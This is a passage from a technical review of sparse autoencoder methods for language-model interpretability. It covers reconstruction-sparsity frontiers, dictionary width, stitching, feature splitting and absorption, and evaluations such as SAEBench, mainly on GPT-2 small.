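|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6, 845, 7,243 | 161, 357, 366 |
| TopK | 0, 0, 0 | 27, 91, 205 |
| BatchTopK | 0, 0, 0 | 17, 91, 288 |
| ConSDL | 0, 0, 32 | 0, 2, 33 |
| MP-SAE | 0, 0, 0 | 517, 1,292, 3,033 |

Choi and colleagues count duplicates by grouping latents whose dictionary directions all have pairwise cosine similarities above a threshold. They average the count over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, so most of these latents need not be exact copies.

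At low L0, doubling the width of the ReLU SAEs from 6,144 to 12,288 did not improve the variance explained, because dead latents left slightly fewer live ones at the larger width (about 5,000, down from 5,300). TopK's lead over ReLU therefore grows with width at an L0 of 32, from 0.02 to 0.06. At an L0 of 128, where few ReLU latents die, the lead stays at 0.02 or 0.03. Choi and colleagues gave the TopK SAEs an auxiliary loss against dead latents but describe no such measure for ReLU. OpenAI found, probably on GPT-4, that TopK's advantage grows with width at an L0 of 128, but the GPT-2 small results show no clear growth at that L0 over this range of widths.

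The ReLU and ConSDL rows may also understate how well those methods can reconstruct. Both control L0 through a penalty, so Choi and colleagues trained several versions of each. From those within 15% of the target L0, they chose the one with the best combination of agreement between seeds and usable latents, without considering reconstruction error. ConSDL's results on Pythia-160M show the effect. With 3,072 latents, its variance explained falls from 0.88 to 0.86 as L0 rises from 34 to 119, although more active latents should allow a better reconstruction. The ConSDL points therefore do not trace the best reconstruction the method can achieve at each L0. Choi and colleagues also used 13 refitting steps at the lowest L0 and only four at the highest, which may have left more shrinkage uncorrected at the highest.

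### MP-SAE's lead

MP-SAE has the lowest normalised MSE at every width and L0 on both models. At 4× width and an L0 of 32, its normalised MSE on GPT-2 small is 0.02, less than a fifth of TopK's 0.11. On Pythia-160M the difference is smaller, 0.04 against 0.10. For each width and seed, Choi and colleagues trained one dictionary with 10 or 32 pursuit steps, then let the pursuit continue to each of the three target L0 values at test time. Training a separate dictionary for each L0 might reduce the error further.

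MP-SAE chooses latents greedily, which directly reduces squared error, so it should have some advantage. But ConSDL also optimises the code for each activation, and its error is close to TopK's. Replacing the one-pass encoder is therefore not enough to get MP-SAE's result.

About 17% of MP-SAE's latents are duplicates at 4× width, and 25% are at 16×. Matching pursuit may allow this because once a latent fires, the residual is perpendicular to its direction, leaving little for a near-copy to reconstruct on that token. The two copies therefore rarely interfere, and training doesn't push them to differ. The duplicates waste some of the extra width, which is consistent with the rounded score barely changing when the width quadruples.

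MP-SAE is also slow, because it compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step. On Pythia-160M activations, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 128, encoding one token takes 31 microseconds, compared with 8.2 for ConSDL and 0.37 for TopK. MP-SAE leads at equal width and L0, but the same compute could run a far wider TopK SAE.

### Squared error and the model's predictions

End-to-end SAEs, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, train on the language model's output instead of on squared error. The loss penalises the change in that output when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. For a small error $e = \hat{x} - x$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new predictions is approximately

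$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}F\,e ,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction in activation space. Squared error, $e^{\top}e$, ignores these differences. An end-to-end SAE can ignore directions that hardly affect the output and spend its latents on the rest. Its squared error may then be large even if it preserves the predictions well, so a plot of MSE against L0 would rank it unfairly. The reverse can happen to a method that lowers squared error in directions the model barely uses.

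Among the methods above, the Switch results depend least on this choice. Mudide and colleagues found the same order in squared error and in loss recovered, both at equal compute and at equal width. In their experiments at other layers and positions, Switch SAEs worked well on the residual stream but less well on the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

Brzozowski and Chung combined aligned training with p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with $\sum_j z_j^p$ and lowers $p$ during training so that the penalty better approximates the number of active latents. On Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, the combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels. But at one end of the sparsity range, p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the loss, even though about 27% of its latents were dead.

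The largest gap in the evidence is for MP-SAE, because Choi and colleagues measure its reconstruction on GPT-2 small only by variance explained and do not report how the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs trained by different methods can have the same squared error but raise GPT-2 small's loss by different amounts. An error one fifth as large therefore does not necessarily mean a loss increase one fifth as large, and the change in cross-entropy would have to be measured directly.

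## From 768 to 98,304 latents at one sparsity penalty, 2024 to 2025

A series of eight ReLU SAEs from 2024 ranges from 768 latents, one for each dimension of the residual stream, to 98,304. The largest is 128 times as wide as the smallest, compared with four times in the comparison by Choi and colleagues. Bussmann and Leask used the series in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* to study what a dictionary gains as it grows, and Leask and colleagues extended the work in 2025.

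All eight SAEs take their input from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and differ only in width. Each was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText in sequences of up to 128 tokens, with batches of 4,096 tokens, a learning rate of 0.0004 and a sparsity penalty λ of 0.00008.

| Latents | L0 | Mean density | MSE | Slope | Loss recovered (zeros) | Loss recovered (mean) | Loss increase (nats, estimated) |
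|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 | – | 91.5% | 87.6% | 0.68 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.6% | 2.22 | −0.29 | 94.2% | 91.5% | 0.46 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 1.89 | −0.23 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% | 1.63 | −0.21 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 0.28 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 | −0.16 | 97.1% | 95.8% | 0.23 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% | 1.33 | −0.13 | 97.5% | 96.3% | 0.20 |
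| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.086% | 1.21 | −0.14 | 97.8% | 96.7% | 0.18 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.045% | 1.14 | −0.08 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0.16 |

The slope is the exponent of the power law that would join each MSE to the one above it.

The last column converts loss recovered into the change in cross-entropy. The conversion uses GPT-2 small's loss with the activation deleted, which is 11.28 in the training logs in *Jbloom's workspace*, the account of Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the 2025 paper. The logs cover eight runs with the same widths and settings as these SAEs, and are almost certainly from their training. The unmodified model's loss is about 3.3, so deleting the activation raises the loss by about 8.0 nats, and an SAE that recovers 98% of that increase still adds 0.16 nats. The estimates are rough because the two losses come from different samples of text.

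From the narrowest SAE to the widest, MSE falls by a factor of 2.4 and the estimated loss increase by a factor of more than four. Each unit of squared error therefore does less harm to the model's predictions in the wide SAEs.

Mean density falls by a factor of about 100, with the average latent firing on one token in 22 in the narrowest SAE and one in about 2,200 in the widest. Bloom's rule of thumb is that latents firing on more than one token in 100 are too dense. This can't apply to the three narrowest SAEs, where the average latent exceeds that limit.

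### Why L0 changes when the penalty does not

L0 rises by a quarter over the first three doublings and then stays between 42.4 and 43.9. It is tempting to conclude that λ holds L0 at about 43 once the dictionary is wide enough, but λ does something else. Let $u_j$ be the direction of latent $j$, with length one, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the latent's value to zero gives

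$$u_j \cdot e = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

for every active latent. For inactive latents, $u_j \cdot e$ is at most $\lambda/2$. (This holds for the best possible code, which a trained encoder only approximates.) So λ determines how much error remains along the direction of each active latent, but not how many latents are active.

Widening the dictionary can raise or lower L0. A latent for something the smaller dictionary missed will raise L0 by firing on some tokens, while a latent for a common combination can lower it by replacing two or more general ones. The first effect is stronger up to about 6,144 latents, after which the two roughly cancel.

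In the logs, the codes keep changing even while L0 is level. The L1 norm, which the penalty acts on directly, peaks at 170 with 1,536 latents and falls to 143 with 49,152. The average value per active latent (L1 divided by L0) is 4.5 in the narrowest SAE and 3.3 in the widest. These L1 figures come from the last recorded training batch, so small differences between them mean little.

The same λ can give a different L0 even at the same width. Bloom's earlier SAE for this layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, was also trained with 24,576 latents, the same λ and 300 million tokens. Its L0 is 65.5, compared with 42.9 in the later series, although Bloom's model card, *Feature Splitting SAEs*, describes the method as identical. A ghost-gradient bug fix between the two releases could have caused the difference, but this is a guess. Anyone who reuses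 a published λ should therefore measure L0 again.

### Why the error curve flattens

The first doubling of width lowers MSE by 18% and the last by about 5%. The error term in Bloom's logs is on a different scale, but it flattens in the same way, with slopes that shrink from −0.28 to −0.09. A single power law can't describe this. A power law plus a constant,

$$\text{MSE} \approx 0.94 + 1.78\left(\frac{n}{768}\right)^{-0.445},$$

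comes within about 1.5% of all eight values. If it continued to hold, an infinitely wide SAE would still have an MSE of 0.94, about four fifths of the error of the widest one here.

That constant could be the irreducible error that Gao and colleagues describe, perhaps from activations with a component close to noise. However, the L1 penalty could produce a similar floor. By the condition above, an error of $\lambda/2$ remains along the direction of each active latent. If those directions are perpendicular, the squared error on an average token is at least

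$$L_0\,\frac{\lambda^2}{4},$$

and in this series neither λ nor L0 falls as the dictionary grows. More latents would not remove this part of the error, but a smaller penalty would.

Short training is another possible cause. In 300 million tokens, an average latent fires nearly 14 million times in the narrowest SAE but only about 134,000 times in the widest, where a latent a hundred times rarer than average fires about 1,300 times. The learning rate is also the same at every width, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable rate for TopK SAEs is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. By that rule, it would be about 11 times lower for the widest SAE than for the narrowest. The short training and fixed learning rate probably hurt the wide SAEs most.

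Dead latents could also have flattened the curve. Neither the 2024 post nor the 2025 paper gives the number of dead latents, but the logs offer indirect evidence, because the ghost-gradient loss is zero at the last recorded step in all eight runs. According to *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, a report on Bloom's earlier training runs, this loss is zero unless some latent has not fired for 5,000 steps, or about 20 million tokens. If the code worked the same way here, none of the SAEs had dead latents by that definition. That would be surprising for a dictionary of 98,304, given how many ReLU latents died in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. Even then, some latents could have fired only once every few million tokens and contributed almost nothing.

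Separating these causes would take more runs at the same widths, with longer training, a learning rate tuned for each width, and several values of λ. Without those runs, 0.94 describes only this series and should not be taken as a property of GPT-2 small.

### Stitching latents from one SAE into another

A wider SAE could reconstruct better because it represents things the narrower one misses, or because it describes the same things more precisely. Bussmann and Leask tested this by moving latents between SAEs, a method they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so they could compute a latent's value with its own encoder and add its term to another SAE's reconstruction. The SAEs' offsets are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997, so they hardly affect the result.

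The first experiment added each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time. The change in MSE indicates whether the latent brings new information. If the smaller SAE misses a component of size $a$ in some direction of an activation, adding a latent that supplies it removes a squared error of $a^2$. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs that component, the added latent supplies a second copy and creates a squared error of $a^2$.

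Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Bussmann and Leask classified each latent by the highest cosine similarity between its dictionary direction and those in the smaller SAE. They called a latent novel if this value was at most 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it was higher.

| Latents added to the 768-latent SAE | Lowered MSE | Raised MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel | 628 | 29 |
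| 879 reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The rule works well for novel latents, 96% of which lower the error. It is less reliable for reconstruction latents, since a third of them also lower the error and so must carry some information the smaller SAE lacks. Bussmann and Leask admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In this pair of SAEs, 43% of the wider SAE's latents are novel, while Bussmann and Leask's overall estimate is about 35%.

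One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The latent with the most similar direction in the 768-latent SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's MSE is 0.59 higher on tokens where the "make sure" latent fires than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. The 657 novel latents show a similar pattern on average.

The "make sure" latent, though "novel", partly overlaps with something the smaller SAE already had. Its best match there has a cosine similarity of 0.35. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the best match among 768 random directions would rarely exceed 0.15.

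Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size to check whether novel latents could come from chance differences between training runs. In these comparisons, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. This figure would be much lower if different runs produced mostly different dictionaries, so most of the novel latents in a wider SAE seem to come from its width.

### How novel latents and swaps affect L0

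Adding all 657 novel latents to the 768-latent SAE lowers its MSE by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs. The combined dictionary has 1,425 latents and an L0 of 53.1, higher than either original SAE. Moving a latent between SAEs doesn't change when it fires, so the novel latents account for about 18 of those 53 active latents. The 1,536-latent SAE has an L0 of 39.5, so about 22 of its active latents are reconstruction latents. The reconstruction latents represent much the same information as the whole 768-latent SAE, which has an L0 of 35.

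The second step of stitching makes this saving directly. Leask and colleagues link any two latents from different SAEs whose directions have a similarity above 0.7. Each connected group may contain one latent from the small SAE and several from the large one, or several from both. They then replace each group's small-SAE latents with its large-SAE latents. Almost every swap lowers L0. Most swaps raise the MSE when tested individually, but swaps made after all the novel latents have been added lower it on average, probably because the large SAE's replacement latents were trained alongside its novel ones.

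Repeating the two steps increases the number of latents from 768 to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. At each stage, adding novel latents raises L0 and the swaps then lower it. L0 stays nearly level in the second half of the table because these two large changes mostly offset each other.

Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries from only the novel latents, which they called Frankenstein SAEs. They started with the 768-latent SAE, went through the wider ones in order of size, and added each latent that had no close match among those already collected. They then retrained the dictionary directions on 100 million tokens. One Frankenstein SAE with about 40,000 latents has a lower MSE than the original SAE with 98,304. Its latents came from seven SAEs with 97,536 latents in total, so nearly 60% of those were left out because they had a close match in the collection.

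The lower error is a poor argument for stitching SAEs together, because L0 rises too. A Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents has an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. A weaker penalty would also have raised L0 and lowered the error. A commenter on the post recommended always judging such runs against the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. Bussmann replied that L0 is only a proxy for interpretability, and that stitching leaves the latents as interpretable as before. That is plausible for single latents, but a token with 110 active latents still takes more work to explain than one with 44.

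### Feature splitting and composition

Many reconstruction latents result from feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In GPT-2 small, the 768-latent SAE has a single latent for days of the week, while the 49,152-latent SAE has one for each day and some that cover several. The direction of the single latent is close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

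Some reconstruction latents closely resemble two or more latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the wider SAE has merged them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe any coloured shape by activating two at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time.

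The L1 penalty favours merging latents in this way. Suppose blue and square have perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, each with a value of 1. Using two latents gives an L1 norm of $1 + 1 = 2$. A merged latent with direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ for the same reconstruction, so the L1 norm is only about 1.41. Merging therefore lowers the SAE's loss, even though the SAE is no more accurate and has learned nothing new about colours or shapes.

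When one feature occurs only together with another, an SAE can lower the L1 norm by merging their directions, without extra latents. Suppose a "poodle" latent fires only on tokens where a "dog" latent also fires. The SAE can merge both directions into the poodle latent, so that the dog latent no longer fires on poodles. The dog latent then has an exception that its label doesn't suggest, an effect known as feature absorption. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives that, in general, a feature in an optimal dictionary is never active only when another is active. Dorrell uses the training objective to explain splitting, absorption, and features that split without end as the dictionary grows.

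Because of the rule, splitting is weak evidence about GPT-2 small. Separate latents for Monday and Tuesday might mean that the model treats the two days differently, but an SAE could learn them just because they make the code sparser.

### Decomposing the dictionary with meta-SAEs

If wide SAEs contain merged latents, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of one GPT-2 small SAE instead of on activations. It has 2,304 meta-latents and uses an average of four per direction. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

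The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector, so the directions share structure. To test whether the meta-latents are meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

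The meta-latents also resemble the latents of a small SAE trained directly on activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's dictionary with the most similar directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. Combinations of latents from a narrow SAE can therefore approximate many latents in the wide one. This alone doesn't show whether GPT-2 small computes with general features or specific ones. The model might represent Einstein by combining general properties, or it might have a separate feature for him whose direction happens to lie near related ones.

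### No width gives a canonical dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a large enough SAE might find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they can't be divided further. The novel latents show that the narrower SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAEs suggest that the latents of wide ones are often not atomic. Since widening the dictionary makes it more complete but its latents less atomic, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary. They advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

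The conclusion is well supported for the GPT-2 small series, although every SAE in the series uses an L1 penalty, which rewards merged latents. It is harder to say how far the conclusion extends to other methods. Stitching also works between two Gemma 2 2B SAEs that use a different activation function, but only with the similarity threshold lowered to 0.4. Leask and colleagues did not test very large SAEs and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

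*Position* (2025), the closest thing to a published reply, addresses uniqueness. It argues that interpretability research should prioritise consistent features, and notes that standard SAEs trained from different random starting weights sometimes share as little as 30% of their features. It attributes this instability to fundamental limits of learning a dictionary with more entries than dimensions, but reports that careful choices of architecture and training can still make the dictionaries highly consistent. Consistency does not answer the objections about completeness and atomicity, because two runs that agree could both miss rare features or merge the same common ones. In the GPT-2 small series, SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of their latents, but the dictionaries still changed with width.

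## Whether a better curve means better features, 2025 to 2026

A better sparsity-reconstruction curve need not mean better latents, because the curve doesn't measure completeness, atomicity or agreement between training runs. In the 2026 comparison on GPT-2 small, MP-SAE has the lowest error of any method, yet up to a quarter of its latents are duplicates.

The frontier is still useful, partly because anyone with stored activations can compute it without labelled examples, human judgement or a second language model. A poor reconstruction also means the latents leave much of the activation unexplained, however clear each one is. Gao and colleagues also scored their GPT-2 small SAEs in other ways, and the wider dictionaries, which reconstruct better at a given $k$, generally did better there too.

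### OpenAI's probe, explanation and ablation scores

The probe loss tests whether an SAE has a latent for a concept that people already know about. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a text or a person's occupation. For each task they fit a logistic classifier to one latent at a time and keep the lowest loss:

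$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK step. Because the probe uses values from before that step, a change in probe loss with $k$ reflects what the encoder has learned, not which latents are in the top $k$.

A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from, so it could do better by chance, but this effect is probably small. Among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given concept direction has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.13, compared with about 0.17 among 131,072.

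The explanation score uses Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent by short token patterns. N2G takes up to 16 passages on which the latent fires and cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more. It then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced by a wildcard. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. Precision is needed because a description can have perfect recall and still be too broad. For example, if a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the description "fires on 'stop'" predicts all of its firings but also covers many tokens on which it is silent.

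The third score measures how narrowly a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues remove one latent and record how the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) change at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. After subtracting the median change at each position, they have a vector $v$ with $V \cdot 16$ entries, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and compute

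$$\frac{1}{16V}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)^2 .$$

If $m$ entries change by equal amounts and the rest stay at zero, the squared ratio equals $m$, so the score is the effective share of logits that the latent affects. The GPT-2 small latents score 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for single residual-stream elements and about 64% for random vectors. The effects are sparse only by comparison, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and 10% of the entries across 16 token positions is about 80,000.

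The table shows how each measure changes across the GPT-2 small grid.

| Measure | Wider dictionary | Larger $k$ | At $k$ = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Better | Better | Width matters much less |
| Probe loss | Generally better | Better, then worse | Worse |
| N2G explanations | Generally better | Worse | Easy at 2,048 latents, because many fire almost everywhere |
| Ablation sparsity | Generally better | Better | Worse |

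Raising $k$ lowers reconstruction error, but the explanations get worse from the start, and the other two scores reverse by $k = 512$, where the dictionaries have turned dense. Gao and colleagues tested explanation and reconstruction together by replacing each latent's value with the one its N2G patterns predict, decoding the result and measuring GPT-2 small's loss. A larger $k$ allows a better reconstruction with real latent values, but with predicted values the loss was lower for a smaller $k$, because those latents are easier to describe. The loss with predicted values was also lower for wider dictionaries.

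The improvements with width need some caution because N2G can only express simple token patterns. It therefore favours latents that fire on one particular word, and feature splitting gives wide dictionaries more of those. Gao and colleagues also computed another explanation score for 400 random latents per SAE. That score shows no clear trend with width or $k$, although it partly detects the dense solutions.

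A wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck, so the fairest way to use the frontier is to compare two methods at the same width and L0. In such comparisons, the other scores mostly agree with the frontier. TopK reconstructs better than ReLU and generally has a lower probe loss. At the same width and similar L0, its N2G explanations have over 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of those for ReLU.

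Low error is a poor reason to choose one layer over another. With 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, early layers of GPT-2 small have the lowest error and the best N2G explanations, but later layers do better on probe loss and ablation sparsity.

### Perfect reconstruction with one active latent

The frontier fails completely as a measure of feature quality in Gao and colleagues' limiting case, where an infinitely wide SAE reconstructs perfectly with $k = 1$ and explains nothing. No SAE on ordinary text comes near this limit. If activations were spread evenly over all directions, an SAE would need roughly $0.1^{-768/2} = 10^{384}$ latents to reach a normalised MSE of 0.1 with a single active latent. GPT-2 small's activations have a lot of structure, so an SAE would need fewer, but OpenAI's widest SAE for the model has only about 2 million.

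On narrow data, an SAE needs far fewer latents to get a nearly perfect sparsity curve without learning separate features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. An SAE with one latent for every combination of these attributes would need about 100,000 latents and could represent each sentence almost perfectly with a single latent. It wouldn't separate the attributes, because changing one name would mean replacing the whole representation.

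This example is hypothetical, and the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained are far narrower. Defenders of the frontier usually argue for comparing SAEs only at equal width and on broad text, where no dictionary is large enough to give every combination its own latent. That rules out the extreme case, but an SAE can still merge "blue" and "square" into one latent.

### An SAE with the true features can lose

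Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, raise a problem that remains even at equal width and equal L0. They build synthetic activations from features they choose, so they know the correct dictionary. The main version has 50 mutually perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature fires on about a third of inputs and the least common on 5%. Random correlations make some pairs of features more likely to fire together and others less likely. An average input has about 11 active features, so the "true L0" is 11.

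They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at several values of L0:

- At 11, the SAE learned exactly the true features.
- At 18, many latents were correct, but others mixed several features.
- At 5, every latent mixed features, and those for the commonest features were the worst.

They also built an SAE by hand, with the true features as its encoder and dictionary directions. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the hand-built one. Anyone choosing between them by their frontiers in this range would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

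A small calculation shows why mixing pays. Take two perpendicular features of size 1, and suppose that the SAE can afford to fire only the latent for feature 1. Feature 0 is also present on a share $q$ of these inputs. If the latent for feature 1 adds an amount $c$ of feature 0 whenever it fires, the average squared error along feature 0 is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $c = q$. With $q = 0.6$, a pure latent ($c = 0$) leaves an error of 0.6, and a mixed one with $c = 0.6$ leaves only 0.24. The latent is now a less accurate detector of feature 1, but a better guess at the whole activation.

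Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If the SAE's constant offset already supplies an amount $b$ of feature 0, the best mixture becomes $c = q - b$, which is negative when feature 0 is rarer than usual alongside feature 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects seldom occur together. The same is true of most pairs of subjects in ordinary text, so this mixing could affect nearly every latent.

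The advantage of mixing disappears when L0 is high enough for both latents to fire, because feature 0 then has its own latent and any extra amount from feature 1's latent is an error. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, even an L0 of 1.8 was low enough to cause mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had started that SAE from the correct solution, so training moved away from it because the loss was lower elsewhere.

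### Searching for the right L0

A real language model comes without a list of its features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If each latent stands for one rare feature, most dictionary directions should have almost no overlap with a randomly chosen activation. Mixed latents overlap with it more, because each contains pieces of many features. Their method works as follows:

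1. Train SAEs of the same width at a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, take a batch of $B$ activations, subtract the offset and compute the dot product of every activation with every dictionary direction.
3. Sort all these values from largest to smallest and read off the value at position $mB$. The rank $m$ should be well above any plausible L0, so that the value describes latents that ought to be silent.
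4. Choose the L0 at which this value is lowest, or the point just before it rises steeply at low L0.

In the synthetic data, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both $m = 12$ and $m = 18$. The average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary directions, a simpler measure, was also lowest at that L0.

The evidence from language models comes from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both much larger than GPT-2 small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and tested them on over 100 classification tasks, with classifiers that use only a few latents. In both models the steep rise began below an L0 of about 200, and the classifiers did best at around the same L0. Most of the published SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that researchers usually set L0 too low.

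Whether L0 rises or falls during training also matters. In the synthetic data, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. If real models behave the same way, raising L0 late in training will not repair a dictionary that began too sparse.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the frontier in GPT-2 small. The synthetic data have no superposition, since 100 dimensions have room for 50 perpendicular features. The mixing argument needs only correlated features and too few active latents, so it does not depend on the absence of superposition. But a real model may not have a single correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that different latents do best at different levels of sparsity.

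The reversal also occurs only below the true L0. At the true L0 of 11, the trained SAE and the correct one are the same, so a wrong dictionary does not score better on the frontier there. Researchers could therefore still use the frontier and ignore its sparsest part, provided that they can determine where that part ends.

For GPT-2 small, nobody has established where it ends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test the model, and their figure of 200 probably doesn't transfer, since it is over a quarter of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and close to the $k = 256$ at which dense solutions begin to appear. The best indirect evidence is OpenAI's probe loss, which first improves with $k$ and then gets worse, as we would expect if both very low and very high L0 degrade the latents. The ablation scores also fit this pattern, but the N2G explanations, which are best at the smallest $k$, do not. Mixing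 a little of one feature into another may barely change which tokens a latent fires on, so N2G could easily miss it.

### Supervised dictionaries for one task in GPT-2 small

The sentences about Mary and John allow a more direct test on GPT-2 small itself, because earlier research had already worked out which attention heads the model uses to complete them. That research found that the heads pass on the three attributes listed above. Makelov and colleagues use labels for these attributes to build a reference dictionary by simple averaging. The direction for "the next name is Mary", for example, is

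$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{next name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x],$$

and the reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus one such direction for each attribute. They then compared SAEs with this dictionary in two ways.

The first test is similar to the loss recovered metric. It replaces the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and measures how strongly GPT-2 small still favors the correct name over the repeated one. ReLU SAEs did well when trained on activations from these sentences, but not when trained on OpenWebText. Makelov and colleagues suspect that general text is a worse match for this task.

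The second test, control, changes one attribute, such as the next name, by removing one active latent and adding another. They choose the pair that brings the activation closest to the one from a sentence with the new name. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does when they insert the real activation from that sentence. They also record how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes, since an edit that overwrites everything would not show that the attributes are separate.

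The ReLU SAEs that had done well in the first test were much worse than the supervised dictionary in the second, and allowing more latents per edit barely helped. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee latents that separate the attributes, even if it preserves the model's behaviour on the task.

On the other hand, Gated and TopK SAEs, which also have better frontiers, came close to the supervised dictionary. This supports using the frontier to rank methods, but Makelov and colleagues had also improved how they chose SAEs for the control test, so the new designs may not fully explain the result. For the TopK SAEs, the researchers set $k$ to 3, the number of attributes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument implies that a TopK SAE should be least prone to mixing features at this setting, but nobody knows which value to choose for ordinary text.

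This test is also limited as evidence about published GPT-2 small SAEs, because those are mostly trained on the residual stream and on general text, whereas the successful SAEs here were trained inside particular attention heads on one type of sentence. The test also depends on the three attributes being the right ones. An SAE that divided the same information in another useful way could still do well on the control test, which can use any latents, but it would not do well on a score based on matching the attributes.

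### SAEBench and the ranking of methods

Karvonen and colleagues made the broadest comparison between the frontier and other measures. They trained over 200 SAEs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered is one of their eight measures. In another, a language model describes each latent and then uses the description to predict where it fires. Several others use labelled concepts. Spurious correlation removal, for instance, starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The experimenter deletes a few gender-related latents and checks whether the classifier then recognises professions more accurately. This works only if a small group of latents contains most of the information about gender and little else.

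On Gemma 2 2B, the frontier predicted these scores poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they scored best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. Gated SAEs did better than p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on feature absorption. The standard ReLU SAE came last in reconstruction and, consistent with that, did worse than the other methods on most measures. But wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at classifying a concept from a single latent.

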